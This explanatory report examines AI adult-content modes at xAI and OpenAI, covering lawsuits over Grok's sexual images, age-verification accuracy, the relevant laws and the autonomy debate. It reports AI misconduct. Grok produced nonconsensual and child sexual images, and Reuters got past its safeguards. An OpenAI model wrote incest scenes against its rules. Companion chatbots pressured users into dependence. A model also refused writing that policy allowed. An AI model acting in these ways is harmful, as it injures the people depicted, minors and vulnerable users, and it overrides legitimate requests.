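That same month, The Information, a technology news site, published an estimate that sexual uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic. In the passage Gruber (2026) quotes, the estimate comes from two recent xAI employees and combines pornographic images and videos, adult roleplay and "other NSFW activity". According to The Decoder's summary, even Grok's coding model often received pornographic requests.

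Two people's estimate is weak evidence for an exact share, and "traffic" could mean requests, time or data, which would give different figures. But if the estimate is even roughly right, xAI would have put a large part of its business at risk by giving up erotica, whereas OpenAI's investors saw little to gain from it. SpaceX also had to tell investors about the dangers, and Bell mentions such a warning in a May filing, made as the company prepared to sell its shares to the public.

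Former employees told The Verge that many colleagues had grown disillusioned with the focus on NSFW content. The Information reported that the scandal over real people's images "embarrassed and disturbed some researchers". We can't tell from these accounts how many staff shared Ruth's view, because an engineer who joined xAI to work on science might resent the erotica without thinking it wrong.

### The people who had to look at it

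Others at xAI, employed to label examples and correct Grok's answers, had to read, watch or listen to the material. Some told Business Insider in September 2025 that they had come across sexual content in their work, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material. ForkLog, summarising the Washington Post's investigation, describes a surge of sexually explicit audio. The training data included intimate conversations between users and Grok, and candid exchanges between Tesla passengers and the car's onboard computer.

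Debates about adult autonomy usually leave these workers out. SpaceXSI's terms allow authorised staff to review what users write and receive, for purposes such as improving the product and investigating misuse. Staff may therefore read the story Helen asks for in private, even if she assumes nobody else will. A company that refuses all sexual content still needs people to examine attempts to get it, but one that invites such content will probably give its reviewers more to examine.

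Allowing sexual content may also give reviewers harder decisions. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line against unpleasant material faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas". Reviewers at xAI have to guess the age of the person in a sexual picture, whereas a company that bans all nudity can reject the picture regardless of age.

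According to Futurism's *Grok's Populi*, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received over 440,000 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 6,000 a year earlier. These numbers cover the whole industry and depend on how diligently companies report.

xAI described its own reporting in a letter to the American senator Chuck Grassley. The center had told the company in late 2025 that its reports lacked details the police needed. By 10 January 2026 xAI had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with fuller information, and it said it had rebuilt its reporting system. The company was therefore reporting suspects in large numbers, but investigators had been receiving incomplete files about them.

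### Who should answer for the images

In July 2026, xAI sued one of its users, a South Carolina man, alleging that he used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material in breach of the company's terms. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, writes that no AI company is thought to have sued a user over its own system's output before. xAI is asking a federal court in Texas for damages and a permanent order against him. By November, SpaceX was suing at least two people on similar grounds, NDTV reported.

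xAI's terms support this approach by making users responsible for both their requests and Grok's output, and by having them promise that they have any consent needed to use a person's likeness. These terms can divide responsibility between xAI and the user, but they don't settle what either owes the person depicted.

More than a dozen people have sued over sexual images of themselves. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is also suing, and xAI has argued that obviously fictitious AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy. Yet its use policy lists undressing real people under violations of privacy. The two positions are in tension but don't contradict each other, since a company may forbid more than the law does. xAI also sued Minnesota's attorney general in July to block a state law with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, according to Gantert.

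The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits of 23 November focus on the company's own conduct, though Gantert dates Oregon's filing a day earlier. Both states rely on consumer protection law, so they must show that the companies misled people about Grok's safety or treated them unfairly. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product" and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". It also alleges that X made false or misleading statements in January, and it seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation, according to A News.

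SpaceXSI replied that people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards. It said it had moved quickly to strengthen those safeguards and that the culprits should face prosecution. No court has ruled on the states' allegations. Reuters weakened the company's reply in February by obtaining sexualised images while telling Grok that the subjects had refused. The company says it screens every request, but it could do so and still let too many through.

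### Which failures came from permitting adult content?

If xAI had offered sexual content only about invented adults, reliably checked users' ages, and refused to alter photographs of real people, the teenagers who lied about their age would not have gained access, and women would not have found altered pictures of themselves in their notifications. Much of that abuse consisted of bikini pictures made through Grok's public account, so a ban on nudity alone would not have prevented it.

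Good Rudi's lapses would have needed a different fix, because the app had the user's correct age and still mixed up the characters. xAI could have avoided this by keeping sexual companions out of the teenage product. The streaks and relationship levels are a separate issue, since a company could use them to hold people's attention with a chaste character, or sell erotica without them.

Other problems result more directly from the permission itself. Virginia argues that most major developers prevented their systems from making any sexualised images in order to avoid nonconsensual ones. A developer that allows nudity has to tell invented adults from real people and adults from minors, and every mistake can produce an abusive image. The burden on reviewers also grows with the amount of sexual material. These are reasons for caution even for people who see nothing wrong with Helen's story. They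 apply most strongly to realistic pictures, since written erotica about invented adults needs no photograph and can't be passed around as a convincing fake.

None of these repairs would satisfy Ruth, who objects to what Grok does when it works as intended. Whether she is right cannot be settled from Grok's record. The record is poor evidence even about the harms of erotica for adults, because xAI introduced sexual chat, nude images, weak age checks and the editing of real people within about six months, which makes their effects hard to separate. OpenAI's planned text-only version would have provided better evidence, but OpenAI never launched it.

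## How do age checks work, and what do laws require?

An adult-content mode can keep minors out only if the company knows which users are adults. OpenAI planned to predict users' ages from their accounts, while xAI mostly accepted the ages users gave. Stricter methods require more from adults.

### Four ways to check an age

The simplest method is to ask users for their date of birth. A child can enter a false one, which is how a 14-year-old could reach Grok's spicy setting.

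A document check requires a passport, driving licence or similar document. The service reads the date of birth and often compares the photograph with a live selfie to stop teenagers from using a parent's licence. No other method can distinguish someone who turned 18 yesterday from someone who turns 18 tomorrow. The check can still fail if a boy uses the card of an older brother who looks enough like him. It also excludes adults who have no documents and usually reveals the user's name.

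Facial estimation needs only a selfie. Software trained on faces of known ages estimates the person's age or whether they meet a given age limit. It can make mistakes because some 16-year-olds look 20. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates the assurance from this method as low to medium and notes that accuracy tends to be lowest for teenagers and young adults, the people an 18+ limit most needs to tell apart.

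Age prediction doesn't require users to provide new information. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company may look at the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The prediction can be wrong when a teenager has adult habits, an adult asks for help with algebra, or a child uses a parent's account.

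Official reports often use different names for these methods. The Australian Government, for instance, uses "verification" only for document checks, "estimation" for judgements based on physical features, and "inference" for judgements based on existing information.

### What official tests found

Australia paid for one of the largest public trials of age-check technology. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports on more than 27,000 facial images and 13 vendors. Its main finding was that age estimation "can be done", and the best systems were off by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 years.

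The detailed results are less comforting. When the systems had to decide whether someone was at least 16, they wrongly accepted 73 per cent of 15-year-olds and 59 per cent of 14-year-olds, even though the testers had left out two providers that performed consistently badly. They also wrongly rejected 14 per cent of 16-year-olds and 9 per cent of 17-year-olds. (The text of the same report gives lower figures for those rejections, 8.5 and 2.6 per cent, and the two sets don't match.)

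Most systems enforcing an 18+ limit accepted at least 92 per cent of eligible users when they required an estimated age of 19 or more. This figure doesn't measure how many 17-year-olds they also accepted.

The testers proposed a buffer. A service for adults might accept anyone who appears to be 21 or over, reject anyone who appears to be under 15, and ask everyone in between for further proof of age, such as a document. They called it a "fundamental misunderstanding" to expect facial estimation to enforce an exact age without a buffer.

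Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital-rights group, had accused the project of making claims in its preliminary report that favored the technology and contradicted its own evidence. The group's chair, John Pane, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025. The group has a long-standing position on privacy, but the error tables give its complaint some support. "Can be done" is true of facial estimation with a wide buffer and a second check, but it is misleading about a selfie alone.

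America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test that shows how well a wide buffer can work. One of its measures, Challenge 25, works like the rule in shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. In the results of 15 May 2026, the lowest false-positive rate, meaning the share of minors whom the software judged to be over 25, was 1.7 per cent, give or take a percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But every adult who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age some other way.

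Age estimation from faces may be less accurate in real use than in NIST's tests. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that NIST uses stored photographs from visa offices, border crossings, immigration offices and arrests, and doesn't measure the effect of disguises or cosmetics. A teenager at home can try both to get access to erotica. They also found that accuracy varied with sex, region of birth and image quality, so some adults will face extra checks more often than others.

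### What OpenAI's 12 per cent measured

These tests concern faces, whereas OpenAI planned to rely on behaviour. The public figures for its system come from press reports about internal testing.

The 12 per cent figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026. According to Keegan's summary of that report in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, the system wrongly classified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. This probably means that it took about 12 of every 100 minors for adults. The Decoder adds that the rate was this high "at times", so it may have been lower later, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week.

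If both numbers held at the same time, 12 million minors a week would have passed as adults. Far fewer might have read erotica, because most of them might never have switched on an erotic mode. But the minors who wanted it would have had a reason to behave like adults, so the error rate among them might have been higher than 12 per cent.

The figure of about 10 per cent is harder to use. The Next Web explains it as the share of users the system could misclassify, but doesn't separate minors taken for adults from adults taken for minors. If 100 out of 1,000 users were minors, a system that classified everyone as an adult would be wrong about only 10 per cent of users, yet it would let in every minor.

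OpenAI could have let fewer minors through by requiring stronger evidence before it treated an account as an adult's. But a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may ask about the same exams at the same hours, so a threshold that correctly identifies more minors will also mistake more adults for minors, and those adults will have to prove their age. In the table below, the 120 minors come from the reported 12 per cent, and the other figures are invented to show the effect.

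| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors wrongly passed, out of 1,000 | 120 | 30 |
| Adults sent to an identity check, out of 8,000 | 400 | 1,600 |

The stricter threshold keeps out another 90 minors and sends another 1,200 adults to an identity check, or about 13 adults for each minor. The ratio is high partly because the service has far more adults than minors. A company can choose its threshold, but it needs a more accurate system to reduce both the number of minors who get through and the number of adults sent to a check.

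It could also skip the prediction and ask everyone who turns the mode on for a document. Helen would have to show one, but Omar wouldn't.

### What adults give up

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been placed under teenage restrictions. According to TechRound, these users can restore their access through Persona, an outside identity service, with a live selfie or a government document, depending on the country. Some complained that having to correct the company's mistake invaded their privacy.

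Their worry is reasonable. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from an outside contractor. Users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age, and adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors are in the same position. An adult mode increases the potential harm, because a leak might connect a person's name with the erotica she asked for.

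An outside checker can reduce the danger by telling the chatbot company only that a user is over 18, and then deleting the document. Most vendors in the Australian trial kept no facial images after estimating a user's age. But the trial's preliminary findings, quoted by Biometric Update, included a warning that some providers were building tools to let police, regulators or coroners retrace how individuals had proved their age. Such tools require providers to keep records that a yes-or-no answer would not.

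Age prediction means most adults don't have to submit identity documents, but it creates a privacy problem of its own. To find minors, OpenAI has to examine signals from everyone's account, including the topics they discuss, even if they never wanted erotica.

### ChatGPT for Teens

The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers in August 2026 restricts suspected minors, whereas the adult mode unlocks content for adults. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the teen version must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

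If ChatGPT mistakes a minor for an adult, the minor gets the ordinary version, which still won't write explicit scenes, so the mistake does less harm than it would under an adult mode. Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety* (2026) reports that the system defaults to the safer version when information about age is uncertain or incomplete. When OpenAI was planning the adult mode, it told Fortune (2025) that it would use the same default and give adults a way to unlock more content.

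Age checks protect minors only if the restricted version also works. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and reported in October 2026 that it refused explicit sexual roleplay, as promised. Other safeguards failed, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The chatbot still talked like a friend, and alerts meant to warn parents of a crisis did not work as intended. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and discussed harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active. That could explain the missing alerts, but it explains the friendly tone less well, because the tone does not obviously depend on a parent's settings.

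The group urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the problems. OpenAI would then have to check every user's age, even for everyday requests such as help with a recipe, and would face the same trade-off between missing minors and inconveniencing adults on a much larger scale.

### Laws about access by minors

Most age-check laws are aimed at pornography sites. Texas's H.B. 1181, passed in 2023, applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and "harmful to minors". These sites must verify that visitors are at least 18, using either government identification or public or private transactional data, and may not keep the identifying information. Typing in a birthday doesn't meet this requirement, and a prediction based on someone's chat habits doesn't appear to either.

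The Free Speech Coalition, the American adult industry's trade association, argued that the law violated adults' freedom of speech. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld it six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states may stop children from getting such material and may therefore require proof of age. He considered the burden on adults incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

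Justice Elena Kagan dissented. She agreed that protecting children was a compelling aim, but argued that adults have a constitutional right to see this material and that the law makes them hand over information about themselves first. She would have applied strict scrutiny, which would require Texas to show that it couldn't protect children equally well while burdening adults less. She and the majority disagreed about how much weight to give the loss of privacy from an age check, but neither claimed that Texas could ban the material for adults.

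The Court counted at least 21 other states with similar laws. It is unclear how these laws apply to chatbots, because it's hard to say how to measure a third of the material on a service that writes each answer on request. ChatGPT would probably fall below that share. Grok is a closer case if the former xAI employees were right about its traffic, although traffic is not the same as the material on a website.

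California regulates chatbots directly through S.B. 243, a companion-chatbot law that took effect in January 2026. An operator that knows a user is a minor must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. This requirement does not include explicit stories.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that publish pornography to use "highly effective" age checks, and a user's own declaration of age does not count. The regulator, Ofcom, has said that these duties also cover AI tools that generate pornographic material. But the Act exempts content that consists only of text, with or without emoji. The pornography duties therefore don't apply to Helen's story, though they could apply to an illustrated version or one that the chatbot reads aloud.

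Telepolis' *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona* suggests that OpenAI may have chosen a text-only mode for this reason. It gives no source, but a text-only product would have had fewer legal duties under the British exemption. A text-only mode would also have appealed to an engineer worried about fake photographs, so the law need not have been OpenAI's motive.

All these rules restrict minors' access to adult content. Once Helen proves she is an adult, they allow the company to give her what she asked for. They don't address Ruth's objection that such content should not be produced at all.

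### Laws about consent

A second group of laws protects people whose likenesses appear in sexual images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or computer-generated, of identifiable people without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The crime is publishing an image or threatening to publish it, so the law does little about a fake that its maker keeps private.

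Britain goes further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it. This restricts production itself, which seems closer to Ruth's view, but the offence still depends on the wishes of an identifiable person. The same image would be lawful if that person had agreed to it, and the offence doesn't cover images of people who don't exist.

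The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, added to the AI practices prohibited by the European Union's AI Act. From 2 December 2026, the Act also prohibits generating intimate imagery of real, identifiable people without their consent, and generating child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant because a child can't give it.

The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery is aimed at images like those Grok made in January, which undressed real women. It is narrower than headlines make it sound, because it does not cover sexual images of invented adults or written erotica.

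### Laws against the content itself

American obscenity law comes closest to what Ruth wants. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene, and loses constitutional protection, only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
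- It depicts or describes sexual conduct, as defined by state law, in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The test does not depend on whether anyone suffered harm, whether the people shown agreed, or whether the audience was over 18. Texas's definition of material harmful to minors adapts the same test but is based on what would be offensive and worthless for minors, so it covers much that adults have a right to see.

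On the same day, in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, the Court held that states could ban obscene films even in a cinema that admitted only adults and warned them what was inside. Chief Justice Warren Burger pointed to the quality of life, the "total community environment" and the tone of commerce in city centres. His reasoning was very nearly a legal version of the objection that such content should not be produced at all, but he also mentioned an arguable link between obscene material and crime, which is a claim about harm. The Court rejected the cinema's argument, which was much like the one for an adult-content mode with a good age check.

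In *Kaplan v. California*, also from 1973, the Court held that a book without pictures can be obscene. But the law is little practical help to Ruth in objecting to Helen's story. An explicit scene in a love story about consenting adults would rarely count as patently offensive today, and any serious literary value in the work as a whole would protect it. Prosecutors seldom bring cases over writing. States also can't ban all erotica, because the Constitution protects adults' access to sexual material that isn't obscene.

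American law on sexual depictions of fictional children is based partly on harm and partly on the content itself. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a broad federal ban on virtual child pornography, partly because making it involved no real child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law against obscene visual depictions of minors, including drawings, which applies even if the minor does not exist. American law therefore forbids people to produce at least one kind of sexual image even without an identifiable victim. OpenAI's rule against sexual content about minors is broader, since it also covers stories, whether or not they are legally obscene.

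Britain's Obscene Publications Act 1959 covers writing as well as pictures, so a story can be illegal to publish even if it falls under the Online Safety Act's exemption for text. The 1959 Act treats an article as obscene if it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read it. This is a test of harm if damage to a reader's character counts as harm, but prosecutors don't have to prove that the article corrupted anyone. Publishers have a defence if publication served the public good, for instance as literature.

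These content laws neither forbid nor require OpenAI to write an ordinary erotic story for an adult, so they leave nearly all of the dispute between Helen and Ruth to the company.

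## How strong is the argument from adult autonomy?

Since the law mostly leaves Helen's story to the company, defenders of an adult-content mode need a moral argument for letting her have it. They usually appeal to the autonomy of adults:

1. Competent adults may decide matters that concern mainly themselves.
2. Reading private erotica about invented people concerns mainly the reader.
3. So other people may not forbid it merely because they disapprove.

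Adult autonomy is a good argument against a law that would ban Helen's story. It is a much weaker argument that OpenAI should write the story for her, and it is weaker for a companion such as Ani than for a story with an ending.

### Where the argument comes from

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for leaving such decisions to adults in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle holds that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own physical or moral good. Mill excluded children from the principle. He applied it to public opinion as well as the law because he thought neighbours could tyrannise a person as effectively as a court. He still let people argue with someone whose tastes they despised, avoid him and warn their friends about him. By that standard, Ruth may tell Helen that the story is degrading and cancel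 her own subscription in protest, but she may not have Helen punished for reading it.

Mill accepted that almost everything a person does affects somebody else, but he held that society may step in when a person breaks a definite duty to someone or puts others at definite risk. He thought a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty, though nobody should be punished simply for being drunk. Similarly, a father who spends the rent money on a chatbot wrongs his children, regardless of what the chatbot writes.

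In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting men. It wrote that some private morality was "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture that a shared morality holds a society together, so a society may defend it by law just as it defends itself against treason. He judged that morality by what the ordinary man in the jury box would think, and took strong, widespread disgust as a sign that a practice had reached the limits of tolerance.

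The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). Hart agreed that no society survives without some shared rules, such as those against violence. But Devlin had no evidence that private departures from sexual morality make a society collapse, and a society whose sexual morals change still exists. Hart also argued that if people's distress at the mere thought of what others do in private justified punishment, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously minded.

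Hart's reply works well against Devlin, but Ruth doesn't have to agree with Devlin. She can accept that society will survive Helen's story and still think writing it is wrong. Hart also answered people who wanted to enforce morality for its own sake, arguing that punishment causes misery and needs a better justification. That is a reason not to punish Helen or the company, but it doesn't show that Ruth's belief is false.

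American law has its own version of the argument. Police searching Robert Stanley's house in Georgia for evidence of illegal betting found three reels of film in a desk drawer. A jury convicted him of possessing obscene matter, which carried one to five years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), unanimously according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case.

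In *Stanley v. Georgia*, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the government has "no business telling a man" which books to read or films to watch at home. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's article on the case also quotes his defence of a person's right to satisfy his "intellectual and emotional needs" there. Georgia had claimed a right to protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity, but in the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Marshall doubted that this was more than a claim to "control the moral content of a person's thoughts".

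Stanley had a right to keep the films, but the Court soon refused to extend that right to people who sell them. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), it upheld a law against mailing obscene material, even to adults who had asked for it. The cinema in *Paris Adult Theatre* lost two years later. So if a story were obscene, American law would protect Helen for having it on her computer but not the company that sent it to her.

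### What is different when a machine writes it

Defenders can also argue that AI-generated adult content needs no performer, so there is nobody for a producer to pressure or underpay. This argument is strongest for text. An image generator learns from pictures of real people who may never have agreed to that use, and xAI's reviewers still had to look at what users made.

Blanket refusals also obstruct people who want something other than pornography, such as novelists writing sex scenes. The user who complained on OpenAI's forum that the model refused what the policy allowed also demanded that the company "stop sterilizing art", but one complaint can't show how often writers run into this.

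Sexual minorities may lose more than most if AI systems produce no adult content. A gay man in a small town may have no bookshop that caters for him and nobody he can safely ask. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), an analysis of users' posts, reports that some people use chatbots to explore sexual content they fear others would not accept offline. This is awkward evidence for defenders of adult modes, because the users studied described their chatbot use as compulsive.

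Helen can also buy an explicit romance novel, or pay a writer to produce one to her specifications. Defenders infer that a machine may write what human writers legally write. But if bookshops already sell plenty of erotica, Helen loses fairly little when OpenAI refuses to produce it. The comparison also won't persuade Ruth if she disapproves of the novels.

### A liberty to read and a duty to write

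The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished two things that people often call rights. A person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty to refrain from it, and she has a claim if somebody else owes her a duty. An adult's liberty to read erotica doesn't give her a claim that OpenAI must produce it, just as a customer's liberty to eat steak doesn't oblige a vegetarian café to serve it.

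The autonomy argument is stronger against bans than against a company's own refusal to produce adult content. If Ruth ran a chatbot company that declined to write erotica, she would not be stopping anyone from reading it elsewhere. She and her staff are adults too, and respect for autonomy is a reason to let them decide what they make.

A company can also use the autonomy argument in its own defence. Mill extended his principle to adults who act together by agreement, so it covers a company that wants to write adult content and a customer who wants to read it. An opponent who asks lawmakers to stop them needs a better reason than disapproval, but she can still try to persuade the company to stop, which Mill allowed.

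Refusal comes closer to a ban when customers have no alternative. If a few companies supplied every writing tool and all of them blocked sex scenes, they could hinder a novelist as much as a law would, and Mill's warning about social tyranny would then apply. For now, Grok permits such scenes, and people can run freely available models on their own computers. It would be a separate wrong for a chatbot to write love scenes for straight couples but not for gay ones, because the company would be treating some customers worse than others, even if it had no duty to provide such scenes to anyone.

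A company can also commit itself to its users' freedom. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman called allowing people a lot of freedom in how they use AI "an important part of our mission". Because of that commitment, OpenAI owes Helen an explanation when it refuses her request. But OpenAI chose the commitment and may weigh it against its other commitments.

### Is a chatbot like an R-rated film?

Altman and Musk both compared their policies to the rules for R-rated films. American film raters watch a finished film before they classify it, and everyone who buys a ticket sees the same scenes. Nobody can review Helen's story in advance, because the chatbot composes it when she asks. The company can only approve a general rule, such as one that allows explicit scenes between adults, and hope the model follows it. OpenAI's engineers found it hard to make their model follow such rules, and it produced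 scenes of incest.

Taken literally, the film standard would also rule out much of what any bookshop may sell to adults. An R rating allows nudity and sex scenes, but a film as explicit as much written erotica would probably get the more restrictive NC-17 rating or be released unrated.

A novel is a better comparison for Helen's request. She asks for a story, reads it and closes the window. A machine wrote the story to order, but she could have hired a ghostwriter to do the same.

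Roleplay is less like a novel because the character replies to the user. It can ask why the user was away yesterday, use what they have said about themselves, and continue for as long as they do. The nearest human equivalent may be a paid sex line, or a long correspondence with someone who pretends to be in love. Adults may legally pay for those as well, so the difference doesn't defeat the autonomy argument. But it makes the effects on the user a more serious question, which film ratings don't help to answer.

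### Do the effects stay with the user?

Helen's story exposes nobody's body, and nobody else has to read it. Any bad effects on other people would come mainly through her behavior, for instance if she neglects her husband or stops seeing her friends. Her friends may miss her, but they have no right to her evenings, so Mill would not let them stop her. He would take a broken promise to her husband more seriously.

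The main worry about Helen herself is emotional dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of the 2,539 people enrolled, 981 completed the trial, which involved using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

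People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up more dependent on it. One standard deviation of extra daily use was associated with a score about 0.10 points higher on a five-point dependence scale, along with slightly more loneliness and less contact with other people. These differences are small, and the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so lonely people may have chatted longer. The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found some sign of this, as participants who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more.

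The comparison between text and voice is more reliable because the researchers assigned participants to one or the other. After adjusting for time spent, they found that the text group was slightly more dependent than either voice group, by 0.07 and 0.11 points. Voice's advantage faded with heavier use. This result gives no reason to think that OpenAI's text-only plan would have protected users from attachment. Intimate subject matter had mixed effects. Participants given personal topics became a little lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own.

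The trial had no group without a chatbot. Even its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so we can infer little from it about people who spend whole evenings with Ani. Phang and colleagues also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and collected 4,076 survey replies. A small number of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges, so an average over all users could hide serious effects on a few.

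In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner makes people attached to it. They altered the internal workings of a Llama model to make it warmer or colder, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either their feelings or government policy. Another 1,506 people had only one session.

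On a 100-point scale, the warm versions left participants about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Participants at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

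About 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. Some of these participants used the cold versions, so warmth did not cause every case. The researchers estimate that a warm chatbot combined with emotional topics produced one extra case for every 11 people.

Studies from 2026 follow people for longer or in more detail, but with weaker controls. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained AI companionship to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the many who dropped out, but they did not assign anyone to use a companion, so something else in people's lives could explain the decline.

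It is hard to tell from interviews whether relying on a chatbot causes loneliness or results from it. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else, but that person may have been lonely already. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that longer-term evidence is still rare and that outcomes depend on how people use a chatbot and how vulnerable they are.

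Neither randomised trial tested erotica. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, a typical personal prompt was a request for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for. The Character.AI survey measured how intensely people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed. It didn't separate sexual roleplay from other talk, though some participants may well have engaged in it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) does examine sexual roleplay on Character.AI, and found that only 5 per cent of the popular character descriptions it studied involved non-intimate relationships. It draws on those descriptions and on Reddit posts, so it shows what people seek from the characters but not what happens to users afterwards.

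There is even less evidence on compulsive erotic use. *The AI Genie Phenomenon* identified 23 posts about it. The researchers did not treat it as a separate type of addiction because they saw sex as one use of a chatbot, not a distinct way of relating to it. They suggested that easy access and made-to-order content encourage people to return. These features plausibly distinguish chatbots from novels, but 23 posts can't show how common compulsive use is.

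*Sextech Use as a Potential Mental Health Reprieve* reports a survey of more than 8,000 American adults, conducted before ChatGPT existed and covering many kinds of sexual technology. Most groups of lonelier people used the technology less, while people with more anxiety or depression generally used it more. A single survey can't show whether the technology made anyone anxious or gave anxious people some relief.

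### Safeguards or a ban

Defenders reply that even if erotic roleplay makes some people dependent, that risk justifies safeguards, not a ban. Most adults who drink do not become alcoholics, and most countries license bars instead of closing them. In Mill's example, a passer-by may hold a man back from a bridge that will collapse if there is no time to warn him. But if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by may warn him and must then let him decide.

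An opinion essay in The Next Web (2026) objected that OpenAI's principle "conflates autonomy with safety", because nobody knew what the adult mode would do to people over time. Having a right to take a risk doesn't make the risk small, but on Mill's view, uncertainty calls for a warning. The company could tell Helen that nobody has properly studied the long-term effects, and could first try the mode with a small group of volunteers.

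Safeguards can also target the features that make people attached. Kirk and colleagues found that participants gradually warmed to the colder chatbots, so a company might not lose users by making its characters less clingy. It could also drop the streaks and let Helen set a weekly limit in advance that she can't lift at midnight.

Excluding lonely people would be harder to justify. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was most positively associated with well-being among the loneliest. The paper also cites research that links heavy use to greater loneliness, so a company can't assume that companion use will harm a lonely user or that it will help her.

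Critics can reply that a product built for engagement weakens the free choice its defenders appeal to. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that friendliness brings in engagement and revenue. A company therefore has a reason to make leaving difficult. Mill saw a similar problem with gambling. He thought society must tolerate it but was unsure whether society must also tolerate the keeper of a gambling house, who profits from encouraging it. He also thought people should be warned about a dangerous bridge rather than forcibly stopped from crossing it, but he made an exception for those in a state of "excitement or absorption" that stops them from thinking clearly.

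Some AI companions do seem to encourage people to stay. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), participants described companions that claimed to need them and made love conditional on how much the user invested. One woman's companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved him. Another participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, and her companion told her they might not understand how precious that kind of fulfilment was to her. These accounts show that such pressure occurs, but not how often.

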